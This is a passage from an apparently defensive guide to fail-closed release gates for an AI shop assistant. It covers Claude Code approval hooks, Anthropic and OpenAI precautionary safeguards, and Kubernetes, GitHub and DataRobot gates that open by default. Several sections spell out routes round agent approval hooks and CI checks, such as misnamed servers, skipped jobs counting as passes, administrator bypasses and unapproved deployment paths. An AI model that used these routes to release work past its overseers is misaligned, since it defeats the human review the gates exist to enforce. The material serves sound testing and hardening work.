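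The shop would need separate attestors for its test program and its human reviewer. If they shared one, a test result could substitute for the review, which typed approvals are meant to prevent.

The service checks container images, so it can cover the prompt, filter and settings only if the shop packs them into the image. It cannot cover the rented model or the payment system's login rule, so the payment system has to enforce that rule itself, whatever the deployment check decides.

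### Approval hooks for AI agents

Release requests increasingly come from AI agents working for engineers. Anthropic has published guidance on approval gates for companies that use Claude Code, its AI programming tool. The gates are hooks, which are scripts that run before the agent acts and can allow the action, block it, or require a person's approval.

In the guidance's example, an insurer releases a customer portal to three environments. The hook allows releases to development. For staging, it usually prompts the engineer running the session to confirm. For production, it requires a change ticket approved for the exact version the agent is trying to release. A refusal includes instructions for getting approval, which the agent can pass on. The gate works only if the agent can't write to the ticket records that the hook reads.

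The location of the hook determines who can switch it off. An engineer can disable a hook that is defined in the project's settings file. Anthropic therefore puts compulsory hooks in managed settings, which the platform or IT administrator controls and engineers' own settings can't override. The hook's script goes in a folder that only an administrator can write to, because an engineer could edit a copy in the project folder to allow every release.

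Anthropic also describes ways around the gate. The script identifies deployment environments by server name, and whoever adds a server chooses its name, so a server called "deploy-dev" could point at production. An engineer who alters the environment in which the script runs can make it allow a production release. If the managed settings come from Anthropic's online admin console, an engineer can bypass them on a device that their company doesn't manage. The hook controls only the agent's actions, so an engineer with direct access to production could still make a release from an ordinary terminal.

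The script checks less than the pseudocode above. It confirms that the ticket is approved and that the version matches, but relies on the ticket system to enforce an expiry date and to stop people approving their own releases. The version is a string of 7 to 40 hexadecimal digits, the format the version-control system Git uses to identify a saved state of the code. This identifier would cover the shop's prompt if the prompt were stored with the code, but not if it were stored in a database.

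Anthropic recommends that the production deployment server also check the ticket. This would catch a release that an engineer sends to the server without using the agent.

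## What fail-closed means for each kind of fault

The shop's deployment program returns "REFUSE" whether the reviewer rejected the assistant or the approvals database is down. Customers keep the old assistant either way, but the product team needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. The team can run a missing test in an hour, but more testing won't help if the release is waiting for a reviewer who is on holiday.

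| Fault | Example at the shop | Fail-closed response | What clears the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing | The package has no test of the refund login rule. | Refuse, and name the missing item. | The team supplies the report. |
| Test not run | The test program crashed after 250 of the 400 questions. | Treat the other 150 as unknown, and refuse. | A complete run on the same artifact |
| Result inconclusive | The score is above the pass mark, but the sample is small. | Refuse, or apply stricter safeguards. | More tests, or a restriction that removes the risk |
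| Approval expired | 2 January passes and nobody has renewed the approval. | Refuse new releases and return customers to the old assistant. | A new approval based on current evidence |
| Artifact changed after approval | Somebody adds a line to the prompt. | Refuse, because the hash no longer matches. | Approval of the new artifact |
| Reviewer silent | The head of customer service hasn't replied. | Wait until a deadline, then ask a deputy. | A decision by either of them |
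| Approval service unreachable | The approvals database is down. | Retry for a few minutes, then refuse. | The database recovers. |
| Class unknown | The deployment script sends a misspelt class. | Refuse, or apply the production requirements. | A valid class |

The crashed test is easy to misread. If the assistant answered the first 250 questions correctly, a program that averages only the available results will report 100%, even if the missing 150 include every question about refunds.

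A changed artifact always needs a new approval, but it may not need all new tests. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on and how critical each one is. After a major change to the model, evidence that depends critically on the model becomes invalid. If the model is only relevant to the evidence, the team has to repeat the test, and if it is peripheral, a person checks that the evidence still holds. At the shop, the engineer's test of the £50 limit depends on the payment system, so it could still be valid after a change of model, but the results from the 400 questions would not be.

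Srivastava also covers what happens if somebody forgets to list the dependencies. The team must then retest after any change larger than a small patch, so an incomplete record leads to extra testing rather than reliance on old results. The scheme's default values are only illustrative, and it doesn't account for many small patches adding up to a major change.

A deadline helps when a reviewer doesn't respond, provided that it passes the request to somebody else rather than approving it by default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a deadline that leads to a pause. When monitoring detects that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The pause depends on staff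 following this instruction, so the activity could continue if nobody responded to the alert.

The shop can reduce the disruption from an unreachable approval service by keeping a copy of each signed approval next to the deployment program. The program can then check the copy's signature and expiry date while the service is down. It can't check whether the reviewer has since withdrawn her approval, so the shop should accept a copy only for a short time, perhaps an hour.

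### The rule in formal terms

Suppose each required check *r* has a status *s(r)*, which is pass, fail or unknown. The two kinds of gate then follow these rules:

```text
fail-closed:  release if and only if s(r) = pass for every required r
fail-open:    release if and only if s(r) ≠ fail for every required r
```

The rules produce different outcomes only when no check has failed and at least one is unknown. Every fault in the table makes a check unknown, but an inconclusive result does so only if somebody has defined "inconclusive".

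Software often stores a result as true or false, with no value for "unknown". A programmer who writes "if the test has not failed, release" has built a fail-open gate, perhaps without noticing.

The rule in *AGO AI Quality Gate* that absent evidence can never produce "promote" rests on a formula for each test case. The program tries these conditions in order:

1. If the case produced no measurements at all, the result is "not evaluable".
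2. If a measurement failed that the company has set to block, or that belongs to a fixed list of critical faults such as leaked personal data, the result is "block". The fixed list applies even if somebody has mistakenly set one of those measurements to "report only".
3. If any other failed measurement counts towards the decision, the result is "manual review".
4. Otherwise, the result is "promote".

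Under the rule for the whole run, an empty run is also "not evaluable", because the condition "every case is unevaluable" is true when there are no cases.

The formula for a single case does not guarantee the rule alone. If a case should produce four measurements but one program crashes and returns nothing, the three that remain can all pass, and the result is "promote". AGO closes this gap elsewhere, by having its guardrail checks write a result even when they time out. If the language model that scores the answers returns something malformed, AGO records a failure and sends the case to a person, rather than recording a zero that nobody could tell from a real score of zero. A simpler protection is to start from a list of required measurements, as the shop's deployment program does with approvals.

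Evidence can also be present but nearly worthless. In a test on 1,200 public examples, a cheap scoring model always returned correctly formatted output with plausible explanations. But given one answer that its source documents supported and one that they didn't, the model would have ranked the supported answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger model reached about 78%. AGO therefore lets a scoring model block releases only after the company has compared its scores with human judgements in the same field, and each new version of the model needs a new comparison.

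### When the average passes and the lower bound fails

A result based on a small sample can look like a pass when it should count as unknown. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that an AI system would need before operating in a particular setting. The system is scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and each score must reach its own threshold. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold. If required evidence is missing, scoring doesn't begin, and the system is denied or referred to a person.

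The shop can apply the lower-bound rule to a single claim. Before testing, the head of customer service decides that the assistant must hand over at least 95% of the complaints that need an employee. The team tries 100 such complaints and the assistant hands over 97. Although 97% is above the threshold, the assistant fails because the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is below it. The interval runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%, so the true rate could easily be below 95%. If the assistant handed over 485 of 500 complaints, which is also 97%, the lower bound would be about 95.1% and the assistant would pass.

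The rule refuses many good assistants when there are few tests. With 100 complaints, only a perfect score passes, because the interval for a score of 99 starts at about 94.6%. An assistant with a true accuracy of 97% would be refused more than 19 times out of 20. A company that adopts the rule has to pay for enough tests to avoid refusing good assistants this often.

AGO is more lenient with thin evidence than with missing evidence. To compare a new version with the old one, it estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is lower by more than three percentage points. By default, it calls for a review if that probability is at least 50% and blocks the release if it is at least 80%. A new version with a 45% chance of being that much worse would pass this comparison.

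In simulations, the developers tested new versions that were five percentage points worse than the old ones, using a review threshold of 40%, which is stricter than the default of 50%. With 20 test cases, AGO promoted 33% of the worse versions, compared with 42% for a simple comparison of averages. With 200 cases, the figures were 22% and 29%. But with 20 cases AGO also held back 49% of the versions that were no worse, and with 200 it held back 24%. At the default threshold, it sometimes promoted more of the worse versions than the simple comparison did.

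Saparning's proposal is untested. Its formula defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires a score at or above a threshold for approval, so a literal implementation would approve the most dangerous systems. The score has to be reversed so that 100 means the least risk.

### When nobody can rule out a dangerous capability

Developers of advanced models face the same problem with dangerous abilities. Tests may not establish whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

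In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those for any of its earlier models, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required the stricter level if a model reached a threshold for dangerous capability, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to require more protection. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better on key tests than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

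The risk was that the model might help a novice make a far more destructive weapon than they could otherwise. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that when the company was unsure whether it could rule this out, "we want to bias towards caution".

ASL-3 included programs that detect and block requests and answers about such weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, copying them would take a thief long enough that security staff might notice. The safeguards use some extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions.

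Anthropic still released the model, so failing closed here meant applying the strictest level of safeguards that the evidence couldn't rule out. Anthropic also checked that the model did not need the level above. It could release on schedule because it had begun to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them. If those safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back under the same rule.

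OpenAI reached the same kind of conclusion about Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Without waiting for a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

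*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI then tried to settle the question. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers during training. The company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. The first customers got access two days later.

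The precaution therefore turned out to be justified, but it delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks. OpenAI said its higher security standards, which it had raised partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI's response was also narrower than its written rule. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August, it paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements, and it was still planning to revise the framework. One could argue that the new requirements were the specified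 safeguards and that OpenAI hadn't yet classified Astra as Critical, but critics could object that the company was writing the standard while some of the work covered by that standard continued.

### What failing closed costs

Suppose a company makes 500 releases a year and its approval check is down 0.5% of the time. If the timing of outages is unrelated to the timing of releases, about 2.5 releases a year will fall during an outage. A fail-open gate lets those releases through unchecked, and a fail-closed gate delays them.

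Whether a delay is worse than a skipped review depends on how much harm a bad release does. In the earlier example, 2% of releases were bad and a reviewer caught 70% of those, so skipping one review has a 1.4% chance of letting through a bad release that she would have stopped. If a bad release costs the shop £7,500, skipping a review costs it £105 on average. A delay is worth accepting if it costs less than that, and keeping the old assistant for one more night probably costs less. If a bad release would cost £1 million, a delay costing up to £14,000 would be worth accepting. For a company whose releases can do little harm, failing open can cost less on average.

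The calculation assumes that outages happen at random, but they often coincide with urgent releases. A network failure that takes down the approvals database may also break the assistant, and engineers then hurry to release a repair. Suppose 20 of the 500 releases are urgent repairs, and the check is down for a quarter of them. The company would then make 5 urgent releases and about 2.4 ordinary ones a year during outages.

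This makes both defaults worse. With a fail-open gate, 5 hurried releases go out unchecked. If 10% of hurried releases are bad, ten times as many catchable faults get through as in the original estimate for 2.5 releases. With a fail-closed gate, 5 repairs wait while customers put up with the fault the repairs were meant to fix.

Adding more checks also means that failing closed delays more releases. If a release needs ten checks, each down 0.5% of the time independently of the others, at least one will be down about 4.9% of the time. That would delay about 24 of the 500 releases. Making the checks more reliable reduces delays if the gate fails closed and unchecked releases if it fails open. The company can also run the checks on a different network from the product, so that one failure is less likely to stop both.

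### Live services

The best argument for failing open comes from services people already use. On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services returned errors worldwide. Google Cloud's incident report traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks each request to Google's services against policies and usage limits.

In late May, Google had added a new check on usage limits to Service Control. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, but nobody noticed because the code didn't run until somebody changed a policy. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and copies of Service Control crashed everywhere. Engineers found the cause within about 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code within about 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database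 they relied on.

Google promised to redesign the program so that each check is isolated and fails open. If a usage check breaks, requests will go through without it. This is sensible because letting some customers exceed their limits for an hour does far less harm than refusing service to everyone.

Refusing a release does much less harm than Google's outage did, because the shop's customers keep the old assistant, whereas Google's customers lost a service they depended on. The outage also supports stricter release gates. Google had not put the new code behind a switch for turning the feature on gradually, and Google reported that such a switch would have exposed the fault in testing.

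The argument for failing open does apply to approval checks in the serving layer, which run while customers are using the product. If the shop's check can't reach the approvals database, it shouldn't cut customers off mid-conversation. It can keep serving the last version it verified and refuse only changes. Different functions can also have different defaults. If the system that looks up order numbers is down, the assistant can keep answering questions about deliveries while the payment system refuses refunds.

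OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Astra's customers. If its monitor suspects the model is doing something unauthorised, people using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. If a program is using the model with no person present, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Rollback, emergency bypass and waivers

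A fail-closed gate needs planned exceptions, because people who have no permitted route in an emergency will look for one that nobody has planned.

A rollback should need no new review. If the new assistant starts giving wrong delivery dates, any engineer on duty should be able to restore the old one immediately. The deployment program still has to confirm that the old version's files match the approved hash and that nobody has withdrawn the approval. It should keep the hash and the approval status on its own disk, so that a rollback works when the approvals database is down.

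A rollback can fail for reasons unrelated to the gate. The developer may have retired the old model, or the old prompt may refer to a returns policy that the shop has since changed. The team should test the rollback before the release and keep the old version's approval current for as long as the shop relies on it as a fallback. If the old version is dangerous, the shop needs another safe state, such as a page that gives customers a telephone number.

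An emergency bypass is for a new version that can't wait. Suppose customers discover on 20 December that a certain question makes the assistant reveal other people's addresses. The old assistant has the same fault, so a rollback won't help. The shop first switches off the order lookup, which reduces the service and needs no approval. That may be enough, but if the shop can't manage without order lookups so close to Christmas, the team will want to release a corrected prompt that evening, when the head of customer service is on a long flight.

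The bypass requires signatures from the engineer on duty, who understands the repair, and the shop's owner, who accepts the risk. Neither can have written the repair. Their signatures cover one artifact for 24 hours. The program logs the release and notifies the head of customer service, who reviews it when she lands. If she hasn't approved it before the bypass expires, the program withdraws the release and leaves order lookups switched off. Two-person rules are already common for privileged access, and the ASL-3 controls include one for access to Anthropic's model weights.

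The bypass must not depend on the system it is meant to get around, so the two signing keys should work without the approvals database. The shop should also count how often it uses the bypass. Real emergencies might account for two uses a year, but two a week suggests that the ordinary review is too slow or that people have stopped asking for it.

A waiver is for a requirement that the company knows it can't meet and has had time to think about. Suppose the shop requires an outside security test every year, and the testing firm can't come until February. The owner can waive the requirement until 28 February, giving a written reason and naming the person who must arrange the test. The deployment program then treats the requirement as met until that date and as unknown afterwards. The waiver doesn't reduce the risk, and under Srivastava's rules neither does passing the risk to an insurer. Governments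 also grant waivers from their own rules, but a company can waive only a rule it made itself.

### Clauses about competitors

Some company policies contain another kind of exception, which lets the company relax a safeguard or continue without pausing because of what a competitor does. This exception doesn't require a broken check or an emergency, and the company's evidence about its own model may be just as worrying as before.

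OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can reduce the risk less if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere.

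Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it, citing Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The strongest objection is that the clause lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and a competitor released a dangerous model whose safeguards scored 40, OpenAI could in principle drop from 90 to 41. A third company with the same clause could then measure itself against that competitor too.

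OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor to avoid a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets depends on how weak the competitor's safeguards are. The requirement not to increase overall risk is also weaker than it sounds, because each of five developers could truthfully say that its own release adds little to the danger from the other four. OpenAI itself judges whether it meets these requirements, although it promises to share information supporting its claim to be more protective.

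Competitors can affect a decision even if OpenAI never uses the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group considers whether any release's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the risk already present from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI's three statements about Astra in August and September 2026 don't mention the clause. The clause may change when the company finishes rewriting the framework.

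Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its February 2026 policy dropped that promise, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

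That argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't remove the danger from the others. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and a company in a close race can nearly always say that it has no significant lead. Its rivals can say the same, and then nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer to.

The two clauses also work differently under uncertainty. If OpenAI can't confirm what its competitor has released, its safeguards stay unchanged, so the clause fails closed. Anthropic's clause, on Semafor's account, fails open, because if the company can't tell whether it has a significant lead, the condition for a pause isn't met and development can continue. Either company can still be more careful than its clause requires, as Anthropic was when it postponed its next training run.

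## How gates come to open by default

A gate can also open because of a setting that nobody at the company chose, unlike a clause about competitors, which somebody decided on and wrote down. The appliance shop's deployment program follows the fail-closed rule, but it works alongside other companies' products, and each has its own rule for what happens when a check breaks, doesn't run or gets no answer.

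### Errors that count as permission

Suppose an engineer at the shop writes a second deployment script in a hurry:

```text
result = run("check-approval", artifact)
if result == "rejected":
    stop
release(artifact)
```

The script works until somebody rebuilds the server and forgets to install the program "check-approval". The result is then "command not found" instead of "rejected", so the script releases the artifact.

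A missing program also disabled Jarmak's hook for code changes, described earlier. The hook was still installed, so a count of installed gates would have included it. Her project documented that the hook fails open and did not count it as protection.

In Kubernetes, a company can choose what the API server does when it can't get an answer from a webhook. The server rejects the request if `failurePolicy` is set to "Fail" and lets it continue if the setting is "Ignore".

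The default has changed from open to closed. It was Ignore in the older configuration format, v1beta1, and is Fail in the newer one, v1, according to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* (last modified 16 May 2025). Kubernetes 1.16 introduced v1 in 2019, and Kubernetes 1.22 dropped v1beta1 in 2021. A company that set up its webhook before the change should check the stored value rather than assume it is Fail.

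Whoever writes the configuration can also override the default. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program run, registers its own checks with Ignore, according to its *Admission Webhooks*, written for version 2.13.

The API server treats a webhook call that times out as failed. In the v1 format, it waits 10 seconds by default, and a company can choose any limit from 1 to 30 seconds. Under the default, the call fails if the shop's approvals database is busy and the webhook takes 11 seconds to answer. If the failure policy is Ignore, an unapproved release could then get through even though nothing has broken.

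One reason to choose Ignore is that when a webhook set to Fail goes down, the cluster can reject the changes needed to restart it. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise, retells one such outage, described by the consultancy Jetstack. Exempting only the webhook's own programs from the check avoids this problem without letting every other release through unchecked.

The shop can test for this fault by stopping the checking program in a test copy of its system and submitting an unapproved release. It should then repeat the test with the program running but responding too late.

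### Skipped checks that count as passes

GitHub lets a team require certain checks, such as tests, to pass before a change can merge. But a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and doesn't prevent a merge, even if it is a required check, according to GitHub's *Status checks* as of 21 July 2026.

Skipping tests saves time when a change affects only a help page and the full tests take an hour. The developers of Pants, a tool for building software, wanted to do this. Pantsbuild's *Skipping GitHub Actions jobs without breaking branch protection* (2022) explains that they had planned to rely on a job called "Merge OK", but found that GitHub treats a job as successful if an "if" condition causes it to be skipped, so they couldn't make the merge depend on that job directly.

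The same rule could defeat the shop's gate. Suppose one job runs the 400 customer questions, and a second job, which starts only if the first succeeds, confirms the human review. The shop makes only the second job compulsory, thinking it covers both. When the assistant fails the questions, the second job never starts, GitHub reports the skipped job as "Success", and the change can merge. A final job is safer if it always runs and passes only when every earlier job ran and succeeded.

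CircleCI, which runs automated tests for other companies, considered adopting GitHub's rule but decided against it. CircleCI's *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* announced the plan for April 2025, but the company postponed it after feedback from users. In *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company said it would instead send GitHub no result for a skipped job, so a required check has to run and pass before the change can merge. CircleCI expected to finish introducing this by the end of June 2025.

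On GitHub, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it, so an engineer could set the review's check to "Success" by hand without running a test. The shop's deployment program avoids this problem by requiring a report signed by the test program.

A team can test for this route by creating the conditions under which a required check skips itself, then trying to merge a change that should fail the check.

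### Silence that counts as approval

A reviewer who never answers can hold up a team for weeks. According to DataRobot's *Approval workflows*, as it stood on 26 May 2026, a company can set the software to automatically cancel or approve requests that nobody has resolved after a chosen period. The setting is optional, and without it the software takes no action, so the gate opens without a reviewer's response only if an administrator has chosen "approve".

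DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*, dated 24 April 2026, gives the safer choice as its example, cancelling a model replacement after seven days without a review. It also says that when an administrator deletes a policy, the software applies that policy's automatic action to every deployment still waiting. If the action is "approve", deleting an old policy approves the whole queue, including any request that arrived that morning, although the software warns the administrator first.

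If the shop used the "approve" setting with a seven-day limit, the new assistant could get its approval while the head of customer service was on a two-week holiday. The shop's own deployment program would still refuse the release, because it requires her signature.

In a test copy, the shop can shorten the period to a few minutes, submit a release that nobody should approve, and leave it unanswered. As a second test, it can delete the policy while the request is waiting.

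### A gate that only keeps records

A company may first run a gate in monitor-only mode, where it records violations but blocks nothing, to see how many good releases it would have stopped. That is sensible for a few weeks. But teams will complain once the gate starts blocking their releases, and nobody will complain if it never does. When the company introduces monitor-only mode, it should therefore set a date for ending it and name the person who will do so.

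DataRobot's workflow for new deployments has a similar effect by design. A deployment carries the flag "NEEDS APPROVAL" until an administrator approves it, but DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow*, also dated 24 April 2026, states that the deployment can make predictions in the meantime. DataRobot recommends contacting the administrator before using the deployment.

After approval, the software marks each new prediction as "APPROVED". The shop could have its website reject any prediction without that mark. Unless somebody builds this check, people can see the mark, but it doesn't block any predictions.

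A tester can't detect this fault from a log entry, because the gate records a violation whether or not it blocks the release. The tester has to send the unapproved assistant a question and see whether it answers.

### Administrators and other exceptions

GitHub lets a company require a reviewer's approval before a deployment to an environment, its term for a deployment target such as production servers. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, as it stood on 25 June 2026, administrators can by default bypass an environment's protection rules and force a deployment. GitHub (2023) introduced this power on 1 March 2023 and described it as "break glass". A company can switch it off for each environment.

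GitHub's rules for merging code have a similar exemption. According to GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022), a company must select "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" if it wants those rules to apply to all administrators.

The emergency bypass described earlier needs two signatures and expires, but one person can use an administrator's exemption at any time. At a small company, the exemption can also cover nearly everyone. If five of the six engineers are administrators because that was convenient in the first year, only the sixth has to go through review.

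GitHub's list of required reviewers can also mislead, because a company can name up to six people or teams but only one of them has to approve. If the shop lists both the accountant and the head of customer service, the accountant's approval is enough. A listed reviewer who starts a deployment can also approve it, unless the company turns on a setting that prevents self-review.

The organization should try to force an unapproved release from each kind of production account, including those that scripts use. Testing only from an ordinary engineer's account would show the gate blocking the release but miss any exemption for other accounts.

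### Releases that take another route

GitHub applies an environment's protection rules only to jobs that refer to that environment. If an engineer copies the shop's deployment job but leaves out the line that refers to the environment, the copy doesn't wait for a reviewer. The shop can prevent this by storing the production password in the environment's secrets. GitHub gives those secrets only to jobs that refer to the environment, and only after a reviewer has approved the job if the environment requires approval. This fails if someone has kept a copy of the password elsewhere.

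A gate can also open when its rule refers to a set that is empty. GitHub lets a company restrict deployments to protected branches, which are versions of the code with rules about who can change them and how. But if the repository has no protected branches, every branch can be deployed. The shop's own program avoids a similar problem by refusing a release when its list of requirements is empty.

An upgrade can stop a gate from covering releases it used to cover. Kubernetes gives the example of a webhook whose rule names `extensions/v1beta1`, an old interface for creating deployments. Version 1.16 removed that interface, and deployments now go through its successor, `apps/v1`. The old rule doesn't match requests to the new interface, so the webhook no longer receives them, although the rule is still in the configuration.

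A company can limit a DataRobot policy to certain groups of users, and a change by anyone outside those groups doesn't trigger the review. If the shop's policy names only the product team, an engineer who moves from that team to a new data team no longer needs approval for changes.

A tester can try only the routes that somebody has thought of, so the shop should also check the running assistant's hash against the deployment program's log every night. If the log has no "ALLOW" for that hash, the assistant went live by a route that the gate doesn't cover.

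### Temporary exceptions

DataRobot lets administrators pause an approval policy and reactivate it later. The instructions describe a button for each action but no automatic end to a pause. If the shop pauses its policy on 20 December to get a repair out before Christmas, the policy could still be off in March without anyone having decided to abolish the review.

The same can happen to any setting that somebody changes during an outage. If an engineer fixes an outage by switching a Kubernetes webhook from Fail to Ignore and then forgets to switch it back, the cluster will work just as well the next day.

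An exception ends on its expiry date only if the program checks the date. To test that, the shop can create a waiver in the test copy, move the clock past the expiry date, and submit a release that depends on the waiver. For settings without an expiry date, the shop can produce a weekly list of everything paused, ignored or exempt, with the person responsible and the number of days since the change. That list would show the pause in March.

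### CrowdStrike in July 2024

A gate can also run as intended and pass something it should have blocked. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack, regularly receives small files that describe new behaviour to look for. An automated validator checks these files before release.

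The fault dated from months earlier, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of file with 21 fields but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* quotes the company as saying that its tests missed the mismatch because the 21st field was a wildcard, both in the tests and in the first files it released. A wildcard matches anything, so the missing value made no difference.

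According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the new type passed a stress test on 5 March. The company released one file that day and three more in April, and all four worked. It released two more on 19 July, one of which contained the problem. The validator checked the file as if the sensor would supply all 21 values, so the file passed. The sensors tried to read a value that wasn't there, which crashed the computers.

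TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's reasons for releasing the two files: the tests in March, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier files. The tests and earlier successes were evidence about other files. Only the validator had checked these two, and it contained the same mistaken assumption about the 21st value.

A staged release would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor program in stages, starting with its own computers, but it sent these files to customers all at once because they were meant to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

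The company later corrected the validator and added a check to the sensor so that it wouldn't try to read a missing value. It also began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

CrowdStrike would have found the fault in March if it had loaded a test file that used the 21st field into a sensor on a spare computer. The validator alone would have missed the fault and passed the file.

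### Why an open gate is hard to notice

Teams complain when a gate wrongly refuses a release but not when it wrongly approves one, as we would expect from Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults. The gate's records may not reveal wrongful approvals either, because a gate that is stuck open produces the same list of approvals as a working gate that has received only good releases.

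Kubernetes counts the requests that webhooks reject and labels the reason for each rejection. A failed call to a webhook is counted only if the webhook is set to Fail, because with Ignore the server lets the request through. With Ignore, a dashboard that shows only this count would therefore show zero in a month of outages, just as it would in a month of good releases.

The absence of rejections does eventually become suspicious. If a working gate rejects 4% of releases, and each release is independent of the others, the chance that it approves *n* in a row is 0.96^*n*. To find when that chance falls below 5%, solve:

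0.96^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 ≈ 73.4

The shop would therefore need 74 approvals in a row before the absence of rejections was statistically significant at the 5% level. At one release a month, that would take just over six years. The wait depends heavily on how often a working gate would reject a release.

| Share of releases that a working gate rejects | Approvals in a row needed | Time at one release a month |
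|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 25 years |
| 4% | 74 | Just over 6 years |
| 10% | 29 | About 2 years and 5 months |
| 20% | 14 | 1 year and 2 months |

A company with 500 releases a year would reach 74 in about eight weeks. By then, an open gate would have let through about three releases that a working gate would have refused. The company still wouldn't know whether the gate was open, because its teams might have started submitting better work.

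### Testing the gate

The shop can find an open gate sooner by submitting a release that the gate must refuse, instead of waiting for a bad one to arrive. The first test shows whether the gate is open to that kind of release, so testing monthly cuts the wait from six years to a month at most, and testing nightly cuts it to a day.

Each test release should have only one fault. If a release has both an expired approval and an invalid signature, a refusal shows only that at least one check worked, and the other may be broken. The shop's decision rule needs separate tests for a missing approval, an invalid signature, a rejection, the wrong role, an expired approval, a revoked approval, and an approver who requested the release or helped build it. The shop should also submit a valid release, because a gate that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

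The tester should check the reason for each refusal. If the approvals database is down during the test, a fail-closed gate refuses the release, but this doesn't show that it would reject an expired approval when the database is working. Kubernetes' rejection count helps here because it labels rejections by a webhook differently from failed calls to it.

These tests would still miss a gate that opens only when something breaks. Suppose the approvals database is down 0.5% of the time, and the gate opens whenever that happens. It would take 598 tests at random times to have a 95% chance that at least one coincided with an outage. At one test a week, that is more than 11 years. Disconnecting the database on purpose would show within an afternoon whether the gate opens.

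Jarmak recommends this kind of experiment, in which the tester first decides what result would show that the gate works and then disables each of the gate's dependencies in turn. For the shop, those are the approvals database, the checking program, the public key that verifies signatures, the clock and the network connection between them. She also recommends cancelling a request, letting it time out, presenting an old approval and trying to reach production by another path. The gate must block a release the reviewer has rejected, whichever path it takes.

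Jarmak warns that a test becomes an incident if its failure can change production. The shop should therefore test on a copy of its deployment system that has invented customers, a dummy payment service and no password for the real servers. The copy needs the same gate settings as production, because testing a webhook set to Fail doesn't show how a production webhook set to Ignore will behave. A program can compare the two systems' settings every night and report any difference.

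Kubernetes also allows a limited test of the real gate. In a dry run, a request goes through the admission checks, but the server doesn't store the change. The shop could test its production webhook every night by submitting an unapproved version in a dry run, without releasing it. The webhook's configuration has to declare that dry runs have no side effects. Otherwise the server returns an error without sending the request to the webhook, and a tester could mistake that error for a refusal by the webhook.

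Testing the machinery also answers part of a wider question about the reviewer. Jarmak adopts four conditions for effective human oversight from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues:

- **Causal power:** the reviewer can stop or change this exact release.
- **Epistemic access:** she can see the relevant evidence before the release takes effect.
- **Self-control:** she can decide freely, without a forced default or an impossible queue.
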